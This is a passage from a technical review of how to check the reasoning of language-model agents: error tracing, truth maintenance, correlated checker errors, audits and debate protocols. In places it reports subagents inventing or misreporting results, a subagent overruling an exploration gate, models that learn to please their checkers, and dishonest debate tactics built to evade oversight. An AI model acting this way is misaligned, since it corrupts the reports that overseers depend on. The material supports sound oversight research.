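The first error in a chain of reasoning may come before the first claim that looks wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives a medical example about what damaged the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 names a cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 describe genetic risk and immune cells, and look plausible. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug that increases urination. A checker that worked forwards flagged step 5. If a system then rolled back to step 4, it would correct the drug name but keep the unsupported claim. The drug name looks more like a separate slip than a consequence of step 2, but the example still shows why a search should not end at the first obvious mistake.

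The paper's method looks for the origin in three stages:

1. For each step, a model judges whether it follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. If the answers are yes and no, the model splits the two steps into smaller pieces and looks again.
2. When a fault remains, the model proposes up to five steps where the error might have begun, including the one where the fault appeared.
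3. It rewrites each suspect in turn and checks whether the reasoning around it now holds together. It then uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

The table compares this with Fang and colleagues' Graph of Verification, which works forwards and stops at the first failure.

| Task and checking model | Origin found, working forwards | Origin found, tracing back | Correct reasoning accepted, working forwards | Correct reasoning accepted, tracing back |
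|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 76.8% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

Tracing back helped most in medicine, where wrong reasoning can stay plausible for longer. It also helped more in longer chains. On the triangles of sums, its score was a point lower than the forward method's with two starting numbers and ten points higher with eight. But it missed most of the planted medical errors, and with one model it flagged 29 percent of sound medical reasoning. The method needs to see later steps, so it is better for investigating a failure than for deciding whether to accept a new claim.

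A premise graph makes it easier to find the source of an error. Suppose the depot manager doubts claim 6 in the bus example, that the bus never needs a second battery. The graph shows that claim 6 rests on claims 1 and 2, about how long the battery and the bus last. The system can check both against the manufacturer's documents instead of asking a model to guess where the error is. If both are correct, the error is in the inference from them.

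### Withdrawing a claim and what rests on it

Once the system knows that a claim is false, it has to reconsider every claim built on it. The classical method is a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for each belief. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) described one at MIT, though later researchers usually cite Doyle's 1979 paper. Each claim has one or more justifications, and each justification lists premises that together support the claim. A claim is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise, though a claim that is "out" is not necessarily false.

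Withdrawing a claim then takes three steps:

1. Mark the claim as out.
2. For each claim that used it as a premise, look for another justification whose premises are all still in.
3. If there is one, keep the claim. If not, mark it as out and repeat step 2 for the claims that rest on it.

In the bus example, withdrawing claim 1 also withdraws claims 6, 7 and 8. If the system had also recorded that a new law would ban diesel buses, it would still withdraw claims 6 and 7 but keep claim 8, the recommendation, because of its second justification. Doyle's system also ignores circular support, so two claims cannot stay accepted only because they support each other.

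A justification can also depend on the absence of a claim. For example, an agent with no timetable might assume that each bus runs 250 days a year, as long as nothing suggests otherwise. If it later finds a timetable that gives 310 days, it automatically withdraws the assumption and every saving calculated from it.

Doyle also used the records to resolve contradictions. Suppose an agent assumes that a bus runs 20 hours a day, that it charges for 6, and that it cannot do both at once. Together, these assumptions require a 26-hour day. The system traces the contradiction to the three assumptions, drops one, and records the combination as a "nogood" so that it will not adopt all three again. It keeps unrelated assumptions, such as the price of the bus. A simpler program that undid its decisions one by one, starting with the most recent, might discard a great deal of sound work before reaching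 the cause.

Doyle's system treated assumptions as the source of contradictions and ordinary deductions as correct. That is reasonable for a program that applies fixed rules, but a language model can make an invalid inference from true premises. When a language-model system traces a contradiction back, it should therefore list both the assumptions and the inferences as possible causes.

### Why the program should do the withdrawing

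An alternative to keeping these records is to tell the model that a claim is false. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested how well ten open models handle this. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority and asked again.

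The models switched correctly 93.1 percent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept B only 46.7 percent of the time when B had the highest score. They tended to drop the conclusion along with its first reason, even though a second reason remained. Accuracy in these cases rose to 74.5 percent when the models wrote out brief reasoning. Across four tasks, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy in such cases by only 3.2 points on average. Training on examples helped much more, but mainly on the same kind of task. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. A program that follows Doyle's rules would make none of these mistakes if the system had recorded both reasons.

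*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents. In its example, an agent's note about Hotel X supports a recommendation, which led to a booking decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. The program marks the note as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification and the decision as historical. A similar note that doesn't depend on the first stays active, whereas a search for related wording might wrongly flag it. The program deletes nothing, so the agent can still explain what it believed earlier. PACMI lets an agent use a claim that needs verification, but with less weight. A gate should be stricter and keep such a claim out of later reasoning until it passes a new check.

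On 300 test questions, the full system made 3 errors. It made 11 without the step that passes changes on to dependent claims, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also supplied the dependency links by hand, so the test provides little evidence about a system that has to find its own.

The main weakness of this approach is missing links. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that following recorded links withdraws exactly the claims that rest on a false premise, but the proof doesn't cover links that were never recorded. *MemShift* (2026) notes that a list of what an agent read before making a claim only approximates what the claim depends on. The agent may have ignored much of what it read, or relied on something it remembered from training. *TRACE* (2026) uses a model to search for unrecorded dependencies and a second stage to confirm them, but it isn't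 guaranteed to find them all. When the stakes are high, a designer can withdraw and recheck every claim that might depend on the false one.

Withdrawal also leaves gaps that the system has to fill. *MemShift* points out that software build tools can safely discard whatever depends on a changed file, because rebuilding gives a predictable result. A language model that redoes a claim may make a new mistake, so the new version has to pass the gate too. In the bus example, the system would have to redo claims 1, 6, 7 and 8, and the recommendation would change. If the city has already signed the contract, correcting the records won't cancel the contract, so the system should also record which people and actions relied on each claim.

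## Adding more checks and measuring their errors

For a 20-claim chain to have a 95 percent chance of containing no errors, at most 0.26 percent of accepted claims can be wrong. With the checker in the earlier example, 1.6 percent were wrong. The obvious remedy is to check every claim several times and accept it only if it passes each time.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows how well this would work if the checks erred independently. The result is simplest in odds, the ratio of right claims to wrong ones. If a checker passes a wrong claim with probability a and refuses a right one with probability r, then

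odds after the check = odds before × (1 − r) / a.

Claims that are right 95 percent of the time have odds of 19 to 1 of being right. The example's checker passes 95 percent of right claims and 30 percent of wrong ones, so each check a claim passes multiplies those odds by about 3.2. The odds rise to 60 to 1 after one check, 190 to 1 after two, and 603 to 1 after three, which is an error rate of 0.17 percent. Three checks would therefore meet the target, but they would also refuse 14 percent of right claims.

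The weak point, as with voting, is independence, which Aksu states as an assumption.

### Which errors survive

Suppose a checker passes 30 percent of wrong claims. Half of the wrong claims are blatant and half are subtle, and the checker passes 10 percent of the blatant ones and 50 percent of the subtle ones. Out of 1,000 wrong claims, 300 pass the first check, and 250 of those are subtle. A second check with the same pass rates passes 130 of the 300, or 43 percent, and a third passes 63 of the 130, or 48 percent. The overall pass rate rises because each check leaves a higher proportion of subtle errors for the next. If the checks' errors were independent, only 27 wrong claims would pass all three.

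Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, builds this effect into the Odds Law by giving each wrong claim its own value of a. Such a claim passes k checks with probability aᵏ, so the share of all wrong claims that pass is the average of aᵏ, written mₖ. Assume for now that right claims always pass. If a share p of claims is right at the start, all of these survive, along with (1 − p)mₖ wrong ones. The reliability of an accepted claim is then

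p / [p + (1 − p)mₖ].

Under independence, mₖ is the average of a, raised to the power k. When a varies between claims, the average of aᵏ is larger than this, so the Odds Law is too optimistic from the second check onwards.

In Han's main example, half the claims are correct at the start, and the checker passes an average of 30 percent of the wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong claim have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they are always the same. The last column follows from the same formula.

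| Checks | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability in Han's model | Remaining wrong claims that the last check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 14% |

After five checks, the true error rate is 20 times what it would be if the checks' errors were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. In the 20-claim chain, the same spread of errors would raise the number of checks needed from three to seven. If each check also rejects 5 percent of correct claims at random, seven checks together reject 30 percent of them.

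### Blind spots and harmful checks

Some wrong claims may pass every time. If these make up a share s of all wrong claims, mₖ never falls below s, and no number of checks can raise reliability above

p / [p + (1 − p)s].

The ceiling is 91 percent if half of the claims are right at the start and a blind spot covers 10 percent of the wrong ones. In the 20-claim chain, the same blind spot would limit the chance of an error-free chain to 90 percent. Reaching 95 percent requires a blind spot that covers less than 5 percent of wrong claims.

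Extra checks can also do harm, because real checkers reject some correct claims and tend to reject the same ones repeatedly. A typical example is a correct program written in an unusual style. Another check helps only if the remaining correct claims are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. This may no longer be true late in a long series of checks, because the wrong claims that remain are those that nearly always pass.

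Han illustrates this with a checker that passes, on average, 67 percent of right claims and 30 percent of wrong ones. Reliability rises from 69.0 percent after one check to 78.7 percent after five, then falls to 62.3 percent after twenty. If the checks were independent, it would be almost 100 percent by then. Han suggests that with retries, false rejections would only waste time, but this seems too hopeful, since retries don't make accepted claims more accurate.

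These results come from a mathematical model. Han tested the method only on simulated claims, whose verdicts followed the theory's own assumptions. The simulations show that the estimates work when those assumptions hold, but they don't show how closely real checkers follow them.

Some evidence suggests that false rejections do cluster. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check agents' work. Programs that rejected everything on their task, right or wrong, produced 88 to 96 percent of the false rejections. Adding checks to a gate that contains such a program would not help.

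Designers build gates with many checks. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes one that checks a whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. Four rounds can take 15 checks. If each check had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting an error in a correct proof, the 15 checks would reject more than half of correct proofs.

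A majority vote among the verdicts rejects fewer right claims, but, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, it strengthens whatever the checker usually concludes. Voting therefore makes occasional mistakes rarer and persistent ones more common. For example, a wrong claim that passes 60 percent of single checks will pass a majority of five 68 percent of the time, while one that passes 30 percent of single checks will pass only 16 percent of the time.

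### Correlated errors in real models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. When k judges make errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

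The unanimous verdicts most closely resemble a gate that requires every check to pass. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be roughly 0.02 percent. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than majority verdicts on the other pairs, which were right only 63.1 percent of the time.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may resemble each other more or less than these do.

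A system that retries a claim has a similar problem, because one checker judges several answers to the same question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small model answer each of about 25,000 mathematics problems eight times and scored the answers with fixed rules. The scoring errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a problem, so eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may arise because certain problems are harder to score.

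Agreement between attempts is also an unreliable sign of correctness in office work. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each, then compared 1,692 claims across the attempts. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, including cases where all ten left something out, and 34 percent of these were wrong. At least one attempt was right on 74 percent of the other 775 claims, but the most common answer was right on only 47 percent. Choosing the most common answer would therefore have kept every unanimous error and discarded many correct minority answers.

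Checkers miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors, as Zhou and colleagues found. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had gpt-4o-mini check, without the answer key, grade-school mathematics answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 55 percent from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

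On harder problems, replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4.1 as the checker cut false acceptance from 42 to about 5 percent. The stronger checker sent back 46 percent of answers, although only 39 percent were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a good checker cancels the savings from using a small model. However, most of that cost comes from the small model's errors, since even a perfect checker would have sent back 39 percent of answers. The avoidable cost comes from the roughly 15 percent of correct answers that gpt-4.1 rejected.

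### Making the checks different

In Han's example, the fifth check catches only 26 percent of the remaining wrong claims. An unrelated check that catches 40 percent of wrong claims would be a better fifth check than another run of a check that catches 70 percent on average. Han therefore recommends using different checks rather than more checks, though the formula treats all checks as alike and so can't predict how much a particular mix would help.

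Using models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of ten people were worth an estimated four to six independent votes on the same kind of question, about twice as many as the models.

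New evidence is more promising. If several models misread the manufacturer's table, the warranty terms or the depot's replacement records could still contradict their reading. A method that fails for different reasons can also help, such as using a program to recompute a sum.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of evidence while keeping the model the same. Opus 4.8 checked its own ten attempts in two separate sessions, with access to the source files. In one session, it looked for evidence to settle the claims on which the attempts differed. In the other, it tried to refute the claims they shared. In an illustrative example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars, based on a draft, while a third gives 120 million, based on the final accounts. In the first session, the model can establish that the final accounts supersede the draft. In the second, it can discover that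 all three reports have the currency wrong, because the accounts are in euros.

A single attempt averaged 49.6 across five benchmarks, and majority voting averaged 50.4. Choosing an attempt after these checks scored 53.7, and also correcting that attempt raised the score to 56.1. A version of the model with the same files and tools but without this procedure scored 51.6 when it chose an attempt, so access to evidence accounts for only part of the gain.

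Shared errors remained the hardest to catch. When all ten attempts at a professional task gave the same answer, choosing among them gained only 0.6 points. When the model tried to refute shared claims, it never overturned one that all ten attempts had right, but it also upheld some wrong ones. In about 70 percent of those cases, it had checked an earlier, correct result and the error was in a later step. The researchers also let the model write its own checking instructions from past failures. In two separate runs on different benchmarks, it arrived at the rule that a recomputation matching the shared answer does not count as confirmation.

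### Measuring a gate

A designer can estimate how much repeated checks will help before paying for them. Han's procedure needs some tasks with known answers:

1. Run the system and collect the wrong claims it actually makes, not planted errors or another model's.
2. Have the checker judge each wrong claim at least twice, in separate sessions.
3. Record the share that passes a single check, m₁, and the share that passes both, m₂. The correlation is (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)].
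4. Repeat the verdicts on right claims to see whether the same ones keep failing.

If 300 of 1,000 wrong claims pass a single check, only 90 would be expected to pass two independent checks. If 153 pass both, the correlation between the checks' errors is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3. The same count works for two different checkers. If far more wrong claims pass both than their separate error rates predict, the second checker adds less than its own error rate suggests.

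A checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and the two error rates need to be reported separately. In Jin and colleagues' medical tests, the odds that a self-check was mistaken were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. A single accuracy figure for such a checker depends mostly on the share of answers in the test that were right.

Two verdicts per claim are enough to estimate the correlation, but identifying blind spots takes many more. Han simulated one checker that always passed a tenth of wrong claims and another that passed the same tenth 97 percent of the time. The two checkers were hard to distinguish with five verdicts per claim but distinguishable with fifty. The difference matters little for a gate with three checks, which would let nearly all of those claims through with either checker.

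### Auditing accepted claims

The most direct way to measure the error rate among accepted claims is to check a random sample of them by some other means. The gate's own verdicts can't replace this. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that its checker had rejected. The retraining made the model worse, but none of the system's own figures showed this. The checker's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3 percent throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent.

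Suppose an audit of n accepted claims finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the audit can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

e ≈ 3 / n.

An audit that finds no errors in 100 claims shows only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing that it is below 0.26 percent takes about 1,170 claims with no errors. If the audit finds one error, the required sample rises to about 1,850, and with two errors it rises to about 2,460. The designer should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound too low.

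Checking 1,170 claims would take a person 78 hours at the earlier estimate of four minutes per claim. An auditor who misses a fifth of errors needs about 1,460 claims for the same bound. Claims from the same report also tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the number needed. With ten claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, each ten are worth about five independent claims by Kohli's formula, so it is better to take one or two claims from each of many reports.

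Language models are cheaper auditors, but their verdicts may also need checking. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a gate that rewrites an answer as a series of justified steps and has small open models judge each one. On graduate-level science questions, 87.6 percent of the accepted answers matched the answer key. Outside models that read the accepted reasoning without the key approved only 61 to 68 percent of it. Some correct answers may have rested on bad reasoning, or the outside models may have been wrong. The study had no human verdicts to resolve this, and in two pairs of open models, the paired models agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

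### Gates against other uses of the same compute

A gate that improves accuracy may still be a poor use of compute, because the compute used for checking could instead go to more attempts at the question or longer reasoning in a single attempt. A fair comparison gives each method the same total compute for generating and checking. It also lets each method decline the same share of questions, since any method looks more accurate if it answers only the easy ones.

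Gupta and colleagues came close to this. Their gate answered 35 percent of attempts at 100 science questions. It generated about as much text per question as eight ordinary attempts, so they compared it with a method that took a vote among eight attempts and answered only when enough of them agreed. When voting also answered 35 percent of the time, 82.9 percent of its answers were right, compared with 87.6 percent of the gate's. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 8 points in favour of voting to 18 in favour of the gate, so the test does not show which is better.

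The budget also counted only the tokens the models wrote. The gate's judges read many more, and if those counted equally, the same budget would have allowed 19 voting attempts. Voting with 30 attempts used 57 percent more tokens in total than the gate, answered 41 percent of questions, and got 92.7 percent of those it answered right.

The gate had faults that a better version might avoid. In one diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before reaching a judge because the system had failed to write its steps in a valid form. The gate also accepted some answers only after adding a premise, such as a convention about units. Those answers were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for answers accepted without an added premise.

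Other tests give mixed results. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a trained checker that scores two answers, with more generated only if it rates both as wrong. With few attempts, it was more accurate than voting. With many, it was about as accurate and used as little as a third of the tokens. In *V1* (2026), a model that scored its own solutions individually did worse than a method that merged several attempts without a checker, given the same waiting time. Comparing solutions in pairs worked better than scoring them one at a time, but a gate often has only one version of a claim to check.

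The amount of compute the checker uses explains some of the variation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that checking during generation saves compute overall when the checker is small relative to the model it guides. Checks by fixed rules use even less compute. When Qu had a program discard rule-breaking steps before they reached the main checker, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 45.0 to 47.6 percent, and calls to that checker fell from 64 to 58.

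Gupta and colleagues did not test longer reasoning, which may be the strongest alternative to gates. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected by the mistakes in their own history, even without gates. These equal-compute tests also use self-contained questions, so they can't measure the benefit of gates in later rounds. A better test would give gates, extra attempts and longer reasoning the same amount of compute on long tasks with dependent rounds. It would also need to be much larger, since Gupta and colleagues would have needed roughly eight times as many questions to distinguish a 5-point advantage from chance.

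## When every claim passes and the conclusion is wrong

A gate that judged every claim correctly could still pass a report with a wrong conclusion. Suppose battery prices fall, so that electric buses now save money, and the city's agent writes a new report in which every claim is right. Its recommendation to buy 40 buses can still be a mistake.

The report may rest on a premise that nobody stated. If 40 buses each need 300 kilowatt-hours a night and have six hours to charge, together they draw 2,000 kilowatts, but the depot's grid connection may supply only 800. No claim mentions the connection, so no gate checks it. A checker can look for such gaps by asking what else must be true for the recommendation to work, then adding the answers to the premise graph as new claims. Translating the last step into logic can also expose the gap, because a solver doesn't fill in missing premises.

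True claims can mislead if the agent reports only some of what it found. Say it read about eight cities that switched to electric buses. Costs fell in three and rose in five, but the report describes only the three where they fell. To notice this, a checker needs a list of everything the agent read, including what it didn't cite.

The question can also drift between rounds. The city asked whether to replace its diesel buses. In round two, the question becomes whether an electric bus costs less over its life, and in round three, whether electricity costs less per mile than diesel. The report answers the round-three question. A gate that compares each round with the one before detects only small changes, so it should compare each round with the city's original wording.

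Finally, a conclusion can be stronger than its support. A summer trial of three electric buses on flat routes may show real savings, but it doesn't show that electric buses save money on hills or in winter. A checker asked whether the trial supports the broader conclusion may well say yes. It is safer to have the checker write the strongest conclusion the trial allows, without seeing the agent's, and then compare the two.

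Training can make all of these faults more common, because a model rewarded for passing a checker may learn to please the checker.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Each of those faults is easy to point out once someone has noticed it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described wrong arguments that even an expert critic can't refute. They were testing debate, a proposed way of overseeing AI in which two systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. The debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones, dispute one of those, and repeat until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. In these tests, people played the debaters, and the questions came from physics.

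Barnes and Christiano found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. One tactic was to make only true statements that were misleading together. The opponent had to choose one statement to attack, and none of them was false. The new rules let the opponent instead dispute which answer is better given all the statements made in that round. A gate can likewise have a checker judge which answer is better given a set of accepted claims.

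They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A version of their simplest example uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least 998 of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one or two are false, but finding a range that contains a factor, and then narrowing that range down to the factor itself, would amount to factoring the number. Nobody has done that for a number of this kind and size.

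Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is known to be hard. But they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they were studying. The method works even in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim both of these:

- A
- if A, then F

Exactly one of the two is false, and a critic who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then split each statement the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

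A checker that knows no more than this should give each statement a 99.9 percent chance of being true, so a gate that requires 99 percent would accept them all. Multiplying the 1,024 probabilities as if they were independent gives 37 percent. The correct calculation makes each probability conditional on the earlier statements being true:

1023/1024 × 1022/1023 × … × 1/2 × 0/1 = 0.

Random checks help little, since examining 100 of the statements would find the false one only about 10 percent of the time.

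A judge who rejected every long argument would avoid this problem but would also reject correct arguments, which can be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. With less than half of each expanded, they already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest critic can also claim that a correct argument must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a long argument, a critic who says it contains an error but can't locate it, and individual steps that nearly always turn out to be right.

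An argument remains safe if it is short enough, or its steps are simple enough, for a checker to reliably judge every step. It is also safe if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion stands unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true:

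1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives its own probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including the probability that they are all true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates.

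The prover gains points when the next round's probabilities, or the person's judgement, differ from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true, and a zero percent chance that all four are true. If the prover picks one subclaim and argues that 75 percent is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. The estimator has rejected the argument without finding the false subclaim.

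An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being changed, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. A small ρ means that the argument does not depend entirely on a few subclaims. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority could flip only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 20 claims that are all needed, ρ is 20. If one claim chosen at random is wrong, each claim has only a 5 percent chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always loses its support.

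Stability also determines how much training is needed. If a debate has d rounds, useful feedback takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. With ten rounds and four subclaims per round, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4, as it is when every subclaim is needed.

The protocol protects against a dishonest prover even when an argument is unstable, but it also rejects unstable arguments that are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could require Lean proofs for mathematics, where a conclusion usually depends on every step, and use debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence.

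Their guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it supports training systems by debate but doesn't certify the verdict in any one debate. The proof builds its estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator of modest size exists but doesn't establish whether training would find it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability. The work is theoretical, and how well the protocol would train language models is an open question.

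A gate can already compare a checker's confidence in the individual claims with its confidence in the conclusion. If a checker gives each of 30 claims a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is at least 70 percent, however their errors are related. A conclusion that follows from those claims must also have at least a 70 percent chance of being right. If the checker gives the conclusion only 20 percent based on other evidence, its estimates are inconsistent, and the gate should hold the conclusion back even if nobody can identify the faulty claim.

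### Kosmos and the weakness of synthesis

AI systems that do research over many rounds have drawn unsound conclusions from sound claims. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad goal and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, its agents carry out up to ten tasks, analysing the data or searching the literature. The system adds summaries of their results to a "world model", a structured record that all the agents share, and uses it to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents perform 166 data analyses and read 1,500 papers. The final reports cite code or a paper for every statement.

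To measure accuracy, scientists tried to confirm 102 statements from three reports. They repeated the analyses or searched the literature without seeing the system's code or citations. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
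| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Syntheses made up less than a fifth of the statements but more than a third of the errors. Some of those errors were probably inherited. If a synthesis combines one statement from data with one from the literature, and each is as accurate as the average, both will be right about 70 percent of the time. Faulty inference could explain the rest of the shortfall, but 19 syntheses are too few to tell. Their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

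One of the system's successes included an inference that went too far. Kosmos analysed the brain chemistry of mice whose bodies had been cooled, and closely reproduced a result that researchers had not yet published, with almost identical estimates for the 15 most affected substances. It concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and then tried to rule out the production of new ones. It found no strong correlation between the products and the raw materials for making them, and took this as evidence against new production. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't settle the question.

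Recomputing the correlations would not have revealed this fault, because they could all be correct. A gate on syntheses could have revealed it by checking whether the dataset contained the measurement needed to distinguish the proposed explanation from its main rival. If it did not, the shared record should state only that the data are consistent with recycling. This gate should come before the summary enters the record, because the record is used to choose tasks in later cycles.

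### Two research papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

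The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the surrounding software. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Checking individual claims also worked. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

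In the second project, the agent tried several ways of detecting a change, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example". The conclusion was much stronger than the evidence for it, and the agent had drifted from building a detector to trying to show that nobody could. The test may have encouraged this drift, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed. In the personas project, the main fault was that the agent tested its method on only a few traits, which seemed hand-picked.

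These faults had been found by a reviewing subagent, to which the agents could send drafts. It saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. It objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general conclusion, and it called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. By Afoud and Wu's conditions for agents, the review was advice rather than a gate, because nothing forced the agents to act on the verdict. A gate could have made them choose a new approach whenever the reviewer raised a fundamental objection, and rejected any draft that only reworded the previous one.

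The project did have one gate, which barred the agents from writing until they had explored for 48 hours. But a subagent could overrule it by rating the exploration as sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Hours are also a poor measure of exploration. A better gate would require the agent to test each planned approach fairly, on enough data to detect a real effect, before dropping it.

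The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own. A designer should decide in advance which reviewer's verdict counts, so that the agent can't pick the most favorable one.

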